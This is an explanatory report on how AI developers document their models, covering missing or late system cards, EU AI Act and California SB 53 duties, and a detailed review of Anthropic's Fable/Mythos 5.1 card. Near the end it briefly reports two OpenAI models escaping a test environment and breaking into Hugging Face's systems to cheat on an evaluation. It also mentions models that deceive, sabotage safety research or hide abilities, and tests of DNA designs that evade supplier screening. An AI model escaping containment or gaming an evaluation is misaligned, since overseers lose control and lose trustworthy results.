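Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. *Google breaks its promises*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta" had published system cards. It also noted that many people considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model in the world. If it was, the White House promise would cover it on either reading of "current". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) repeated the complaint in Fortune on 9 April.

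A week later, on 16 April, Google published a short card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In it, Google said that it publishes one detailed technical report for each model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google also promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

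Google repeated in May that the detailed report would come with the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June. In August a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The dispute was about what counts as a release. Google was waiting for general availability, but people had been using the model since March, and any harm the report might have warned about could have happened before it appeared.

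Meta released Llama 4 that April with a card that Fortune judged about as brief as Google's, and critics complained about it too. In December, Wan and colleagues reported that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had written a detailed one for Llama 2.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card. When criticized, the company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. In May it opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, which gave outsiders some figures but no account of how OpenAI had decided the model was safe to release. The White House text partly supports OpenAI's reply, since it covers only models beyond the frontier. The reply is weaker on safety grounds, because a cheaper or more widely used model can do harm without being the most capable.

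xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It reports that Grok 4's abilities in biology "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and calls this the area of highest concern. xAI had not tested for help with nuclear or radiological weapons. It rated the risk of malicious use as generally low, partly because governments already have strong controls on the spread of weapons. It was also relying partly on new instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before each conversation. People who used Grok 4 in July had no way to know about the biology results.

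In July 2026, critics reportedly complained that Gemini 3.5 had no report comparable to those of its rivals. But Google's list of model cards includes one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, last updated on 19 May. The complaint is therefore wrong if it means that Google published nothing, though the card may have been less detailed than a system card from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also seems to have begun publishing cards more promptly after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the same list, the Gemini 3 Pro card was last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model, so the card was not late.

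*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) compares 22 model and system cards. It calls Grok 4.6, which dates from August 2026, the first Grok model with any kind of extensive model card. xAI had published a card for Grok 4 a year earlier, so the claim holds only if that card was too thin to count as extensive.

By September 2026 most leading developers were publishing some documentation. The website that accompanies the comparison, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The documents differ so much that they are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some consist mostly of capability scores while others concentrate on safety tests, and that developers often run the same test under different conditions. Fewer developers published on time, at least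 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested their main model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had not even published capability tests.

### How Chinese developers document their models

Wan and colleagues scored two Chinese developers for the first time in 2025. DeepSeek earned 32 points and Alibaba 26, and the two had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Their totals were not far below OpenAI's 35, but they disclosed different information than OpenAI did.

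| Share of points earned, 2025 | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information, such as size and design | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 57% | 71% |

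DeepSeek disclosed the hardware it used for DeepSeek-R1 and how long the final training run took. Its disclosures would be more useful than OpenAI's to an engineer who wanted to build a similar model, but less useful to someone worried about misuse. Part of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download theirs, and people need technical details to run them. A company also has much less to monitor when its model runs on other people's computers.

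Even so, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not disclose enough for anyone to rebuild their models from scratch. They gave the quantity of training data but not its languages or subject matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with a full account of how the developers had assembled the data.

The scores may understate what Chinese companies do. All the researchers were based in the United States, although a Chinese speaker searched for further material, and some indicators assume American ways of reporting to the government and the public. Participation was also low. Baidu and 01.AI declined, and Zhipu did not reply even though it had promised transparency in Seoul. Some leading Chinese models now have cards. In 2026 Free Systems included those for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in its collection.

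### Reputation and other explanations

If companies publish cards to protect their reputations, criticism should lead to disclosure. In two of the 2025 cases, a card followed criticism. One appeared a week after Fortune's article about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other some weeks after the criticism of Grok 4. The timing suggests that the criticism had an effect, but either company may already have been writing its card. The schedule Google announced in April explains its longer June report at least as well as the pressure does. The British lawmakers wrote their letter after both documents had appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted either one.

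Criticism of Llama 4 and GPT-4.1 did not lead to a new card or a fuller report. Meta could point to a card, though a thin one, and OpenAI could argue that no promise applied. Google and xAI had no such defence, because they had signed the Seoul commitments and had released leading models with no document. Public criticism seems to work best when the fault is obvious to anyone and the company has no excuse. It probably explains why many cards exist better than it explains what they contain. Three editions of the Index criticised companies for hiding their training data, and most continued to hide it.

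An earlier case shows that naming companies can change their products, not just their paperwork. A year after *Gender Shades*, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested face analysis software again. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the three companies named in the first study had considerably reduced the gaps between groups, while products from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that study, had gaps about as large as the original ones. This rough comparison makes it less likely that the whole industry was simply improving. But fixing error rates gives a company a better product to sell, while listing its training data may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025.

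Another explanation is that customers demand this information. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for this reason. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Yet Amazon, the fourth, scored 39, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that serves other businesses. Liang and colleagues' download experiment had mixed results, so it supports this explanation only weakly. Customers who insist on information may also get it privately under contract, without a public card.

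There is good evidence that companies make similar disclosures, possibly because they imitate one another. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Two companies with their total scores would match on about 51 if each had picked its disclosures at random. The true baseline is higher, because nearly all companies disclose the easy items and almost none disclose the hard ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, took five of the seven middle places in the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Shared staff, shared lawyers or similar products could also explain the similarity.

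Employees' conviction is harder to measure. Sandhini Agarwal, who helped lead the work on the GPT-4 system card, was among the OpenAI staff who dealt with the Index in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues hope the ranking helps such people argue for openness inside their companies. Employees' conviction is probably the best explanation for the earliest cards, because OpenAI published its GPT-2 card four years before any of these promises. But OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in 2025 while experienced people were still involved, so their views were evidently not enough to decide what the company disclosed.

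Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. The 2023 commitments were to last only until laws on the same subjects came into force, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding rules. In 2025, companies that had signed all or part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points, and the code was too new to have had much effect on the scores.

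Expected legal requirements are a more convincing explanation for xAI's conduct in 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, provides for a "full systemic risk assessment" of its frontier models at least once a year. "Systemic risk" is European law's term for the dangers of the most powerful models. The company released Grok 4.6, with its longer card, in August, when European penalties were due to begin. By then, critics had been asking xAI for better documentation for a year.

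## 2024 to 2026: documentation becomes a legal duty

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its penalties were due to begin as xAI released Grok 4.6. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Both laws require developers to document some of what researchers had asked for in 2018 and 2019, but most of what the European law requires goes to a regulator or to business customers, not to the public.

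### From research papers to legal texts

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The strictest documentation rules covered "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, education or policing. Those rules survive in the final law, and its Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. One item is "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them.

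"Datasheets for Datasets" had included almost the same questions for dataset makers three years before the draft. The paper probably influenced the annex, which uses the word "datasheets" for training data. This isn't proof that the drafters had read the paper, because the annex cites no research and the word was already common in electronics.

Annex IV is also the part of the two laws closest to the 2019 model card. It requires the intended purpose, the test data, the metrics and why they suit the system, the known limitations, and the accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to state the software's accuracy for older applicants as well as overall. The annex does not require results for combinations of groups, such as older women, which Mitchell and colleagues had recommended.

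Developers do not have to follow this part of the law yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that companies need were still unfinished. Once the rules apply, the annex's documentation will go to the authorities, but the annex will not give a rejected job applicant the right to see the figures.

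Academic documentation began as a substitute for regulation that did not yet exist, but while EU lawmakers debated the draft AI Act, some researchers adapted the cards to help developers comply with it. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) kept the model card and data card and added cards for a system's planned use and its operation. They interviewed certification experts, developers and employees who would be affected by such systems. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development and to understand the reasons for a system's decisions. Cards can help only with the second. *TechOps* (2025) offers another set of templates, designed for the final law.

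In the United States, NTIA cited the papers by Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues when it described datasheets and model cards in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. It also compared documents that developers had published. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 67% from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages. A few months later, the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. BigScience, a research project, had published a short model card for its BLOOMZ model and a separate, detailed card for the data.

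NTIA objected that readers could not compare such documents, or tell whether a developer was withholding information or did not have it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the agency that long cards did not serve users or affected people. Most organisations that commented wanted a common standard, and several wanted the government to help set it. NTIA suggested that the federal government could also help people find the disclosures, as it does with the public database of company filings that investors use. The report had no legal force, and California passed the first American law to mention system cards.

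### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come under a separate part of the AI Act on general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under it since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

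| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Investigations and fines for these developers |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators, prepare separate information for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

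The documentation for regulators is the most detailed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it covers the model's intended tasks, design, size and licence, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing power used in training, and known or estimated energy use. It also covers the sources and amount of data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. Developers must keep the documentation up to date but hand it over only when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks. The authorities must then keep it confidential.

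Companies that build on a model receive a shorter version. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the model's design and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It leaves out computing power, energy use, the amount of data and the methods for detecting bias. Article 53 also requires that the information give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

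A firm that builds a note-taking program for hospitals could therefore learn the size of the model it uses, which OpenAI has kept from the public since GPT-4. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer may try to withhold the model's size. The article gives the hospital and its patients no right to this information. They can read the summary of training content, the only one of the four documents that developers must publish under the article.

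The Commission issued a template for that summary in July 2025. Developers use it to describe the main kinds of data and to list the domains that supplied the most text and images collected from the web. OpenAI had voluntarily published a similar list for GPT-2. The summary will help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but a list of domains does not show how well the data represent different groups of people.

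Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and basic design do not have to prepare the two private sets of documents. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

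*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers of these models to evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft. Under Annex XI, the test methods and results must be added to the regulator's file. Much of the information in a modern system card therefore has a counterpart in European law, but Article 55 does not require developers to publish that information.

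### The Code of Practice and its two documents

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on how to present this information. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

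The chapter on transparency contains the Model Documentation Form, which combines the contents of the two annexes under eight headings:

- General information: the developer, the model's name and version, its release dates, and any earlier model it is based on.
- Model properties: its design, size, and types of input and output.
- Distribution and licences: how customers can get the model and on what terms.
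- Use: the acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, the systems the model can go into, and the software and hardware it needs.
- Training process: the methods and the reasons for the main decisions.
- Data: their type, origin, amount and selection, and the checks for unsuitable or biased material.
- Computing power: how long training took and how many calculations it needed.
- Energy: how much training used, and a measure of the computing needed to run the model.

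The form shows whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require it. The form brings back much of the 2019 template, including the sections on intended uses and training data, which had shrunk or disappeared in OpenAI's public cards, but it has no heading for error rates by group.

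The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies only to models with systemic risk. In it, the developer describes the model and how it behaves, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and supports that judgement with details of tests and safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the European market, and must update it if the risks change. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has separate sections on what the report should contain and when to revise it.

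Signatories have to publish a summary of this report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. A company could therefore write a full account of its tests for the AI Office and another account of the same tests for its public system card, and only the AI Office could compare the two.

It may not have enough people to do so often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the Act, the office can demand documents, test models itself, order changes, and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according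 to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving these powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have their documentation ready, and that those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can complain about inadequate documentation. The channel may matter as much as the form, because these companies could not easily have enforced a voluntary model card.

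### California's transparency report

In writing SB 53, California's lawmakers borrowed more from companies than from researchers. Anthropic had proposed rules under which developers would publish a system card or similar document with each new model, and it later supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Anthropic already published such cards, so the law would require little change from it while binding its less open rivals. In the bill's opening, lawmakers acknowledge that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but criticize some for reporting too little.

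Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact the company
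- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety framework. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control, so bias in a hiring tool does not qualify regardless of how many applicants it harms.

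SB 53 allows developers to put this information in "a system card or model card". Companies can therefore keep their existing format, and either a two-page report or a dense system card hundreds of pages long can satisfy the law. The clause also brings the academic term "model card" into California law without requiring most of what Mitchell and colleagues meant by it.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make them about how they carry out their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General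 can sue for it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a version that would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Under the final law, a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that fact. Late amendments also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

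According to CalMatters, a California law separate from SB 53 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their training data by January 2026. SB 53 does not require developers to describe that data, so California covers the subject matter of datasheets in one law and that of system cards in another.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these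 safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

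The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The stronger objection is procedural, that OpenAI published its interpretation with the model instead of correcting the framework first. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Otherwise, the dispute depends on what the original sentence meant.

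In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote about OpenAI and SB 53 again that August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and mentioned no lawsuit or fine. Still, the complaint shows how the law changed the position of outside critics, who a year earlier could accuse a company of breaking its promises but could now also ask a public official to enforce them.

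### New York and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it resemble California's SB 53 more closely. The law takes effect in January 2027. Under the agreed changes, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

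Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as filling a vacuum left by federal inaction. Much of the debate in Washington has been over whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it.

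If the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as those in SB 53, California can let developers follow the federal standards instead. SB 53 has no similar provision for transparency reports, so a federal law on model documentation could leave developers with two sets of requirements unless Congress overrode the state's.

### A minimum that companies can be held to

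Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to make voluntary commitments enforceable, and Brookings presents it the same way. The clearest gain is in timing, because the report is due by the time a developer makes a frontier model available for others to use. Google's reason for delaying its Gemini 2.5 Pro report would probably not justify a delay under this rule. The law exempts releases made mainly for evaluation, however, and a developer might still claim that exemption for a preview.

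SB 53 also partly addresses NTIA's complaint that readers cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules cover only information that the law requires developers to publish, so a developer that leaves its training data out of a system card does not have to explain the omission.

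The minimum is low, though. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million could meet it on one page. Even OpenAI and Google do not have to report error rates by group or the model's everyday limitations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically asks companies to choose their own safety plan and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

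California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for one violation equals 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to face it. The same company could face a European fine of about €15 million, and that maximum rises with revenue. California fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might harm it more than the fine.

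### Lawyers' documents and private files

The opposing worry is that legal risk makes companies less candid. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but it decides most of what goes in it. A precise commitment is therefore riskier than a vague one. Anthropic responded to the law by creating a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. This could let Anthropic set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but it could also leave its most demanding commitments outside the document that California enforces.

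The GPT-5.3-Codex card somewhat supports the same worry. Its statement about when safeguards apply helped customers understand OpenAI's decision, but within days OpenAI was also using it in its own defence. xAI, however, published a longer card for Grok 4.6 after these laws took effect, although criticism may also explain the added length. Three companies are too few to show a general trend. So far, the laws seem to have affected the legal standing of safety promises more clearly than what cards usually contain.

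The laws send detail to private readers, but it is less clear that they took it away from the public. OpenAI and Meta were already withholding details of their training data in 2023, about two years before the European duties applied. Now the AI Office, at least, can see such details when it asks for them. Companies may treat the private file as a reason to publish less in future, and the Code does little to prevent that because it makes publication optional.

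### Models that nobody has released

Both model cards and SB 53's transparency reports are tied to a model's release. *Attaching requirements to model releases* argues that this is a poor trigger because companies are in a hurry to release, so staff will rush any document that could delay a release. The essay also argues that most of the danger probably comes from models that developers use internally, perhaps for months. It recommends reports every quarter or within a set period after release, but acknowledges that with later deadlines, a document may arrive after the risk from a particular model has begun.

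Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them against a later system card.

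In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that this triggered no disclosure rule. This is partly because SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and its other definitions are also narrow. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

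The following month, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to require that models be monitored during training and testing, and to require stronger security. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI's proposal would cover the months before release, when a model has no public card, but the monitoring would inform the public only if the law also required companies to publish what they found.

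## 2025 to 2026: what a frontier system card contains

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new language model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a system card of about 210 pages. California's law would have accepted a far shorter document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these versions opens with a four-page summary, followed by:

- an introduction, including the training data (3 pages)
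- judgements under the company's safety framework (31)
- cybersecurity (14)
- harmful requests (18)
- the safety of the model when it carries out tasks by itself (13)
- alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend (49)
- the model's own welfare (27)
- capabilities (40)

Anthropic replaced both versions ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new card presents its parts in nearly the same order. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a long series of system card reviews, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the part on training. The September card is therefore still a good guide to the form.

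Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Fable is for general use and comes with classifiers, software filters that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. A model card as proposed in 2019 would describe the two as one model. For each test in the system card, Anthropic had to decide whether to use Mythos to measure what the model can do or Fable to measure what most customers get.

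The filters also affect ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a programmer's blog post, paddo (2026) points out that they lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When a filter is triggered, a different Claude model can take over. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was on this fallback model. A buyer who saw only Mythos's results would not have learned about either problem.

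### Training data and intended uses

Anthropic describes the training data in one paragraph. The company used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the data. Its web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access password-protected pages. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026.

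A newspaper can use this paragraph to decide whether to block the crawler, and a customer can use it to tell when the model will need more recent information. But the paragraph does not give the amount of data, name any dataset or break the data down by language, although Anthropic says the model's output quality varies by language.

The rest of the introduction closely matches the list of basic facts that SB 53 requires. It gives a link for contacting the company, says that Claude produces only text, and refers readers to a separate policy for prohibited uses. It names the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. It describes intended uses only briefly, as general use for Fable and work by vetted users for Mythos.

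### The card, the safety framework and the risk report

The 31 pages of safety-framework judgements depend on other documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to testing its models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publishing the findings. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers the same risks for legal purposes. The system card reports how one model compares with those thresholds.

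Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and discuss the safeguards in depth. It releases a system card with each model but publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. The August 2026 report describes the company's models as of 15 July, so it does not assess Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used the model's September system card to explain how Mythos 5.1 changed the report's conclusions.

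This saves repetition, but readers need both documents to understand why Anthropic considers a risk low, and the public version of the August report is redacted. Anthropic also says that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but a card can then provide less information about a capability just as it becomes dangerous.

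### One judgement from test to conclusion

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist.

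For CB-1, Anthropic ran three sets of automated tests. In the first, the model planned the complex steps needed to acquire a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on another, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In the second, it scored 0.58 on virology questions that included images, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

The third test measured whether the model could design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, while Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires meeting them for all ten. The company plans to drop this test because it doubts that a design with a passing score would work in a laboratory.

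Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It said it could not be fully confident, so as a precaution it treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold, as it had treated earlier models. The summary at the front of the card says more firmly that Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, so someone who read only the summary would not know that the classification was precautionary. In either case, Anthropic filters conversations as they happen, controls who is exempt from the filters, pays people who find ways around them, and guards the weights against theft.

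The evidence on CB-2 is more mixed. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

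A second exercise was more favourable to the model. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

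Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The specialists still caught problems that the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. However, CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace world-leading specialists, and a good result against ordinary specialists on a defensive task does not settle that.

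Mythos 5.1 also did well in the automated tests for CB-2. In one, it received RNA sequences with scores from an unknown experiment, then had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts of up to two hours each. Its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the participants, and in one attempt it beat the best of them. In another test, it used its own knowledge to predict which modified viruses would assemble correctly, and did better than a specialised protein model used in a simple way.

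Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and gave four reasons. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It went along with the user's approach when it should have challenged it. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of published research. It also gave guesses about quantities such as doses without marking them as guesses, so people without expertise carried its mistakes forward.

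These reasons come mostly from people's experience of working with the model, which is probably better evidence about a long weapons project than a two-hour test. But most participants used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were worse in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The problem is serious for this judgement because the weaknesses are the main reason for it.

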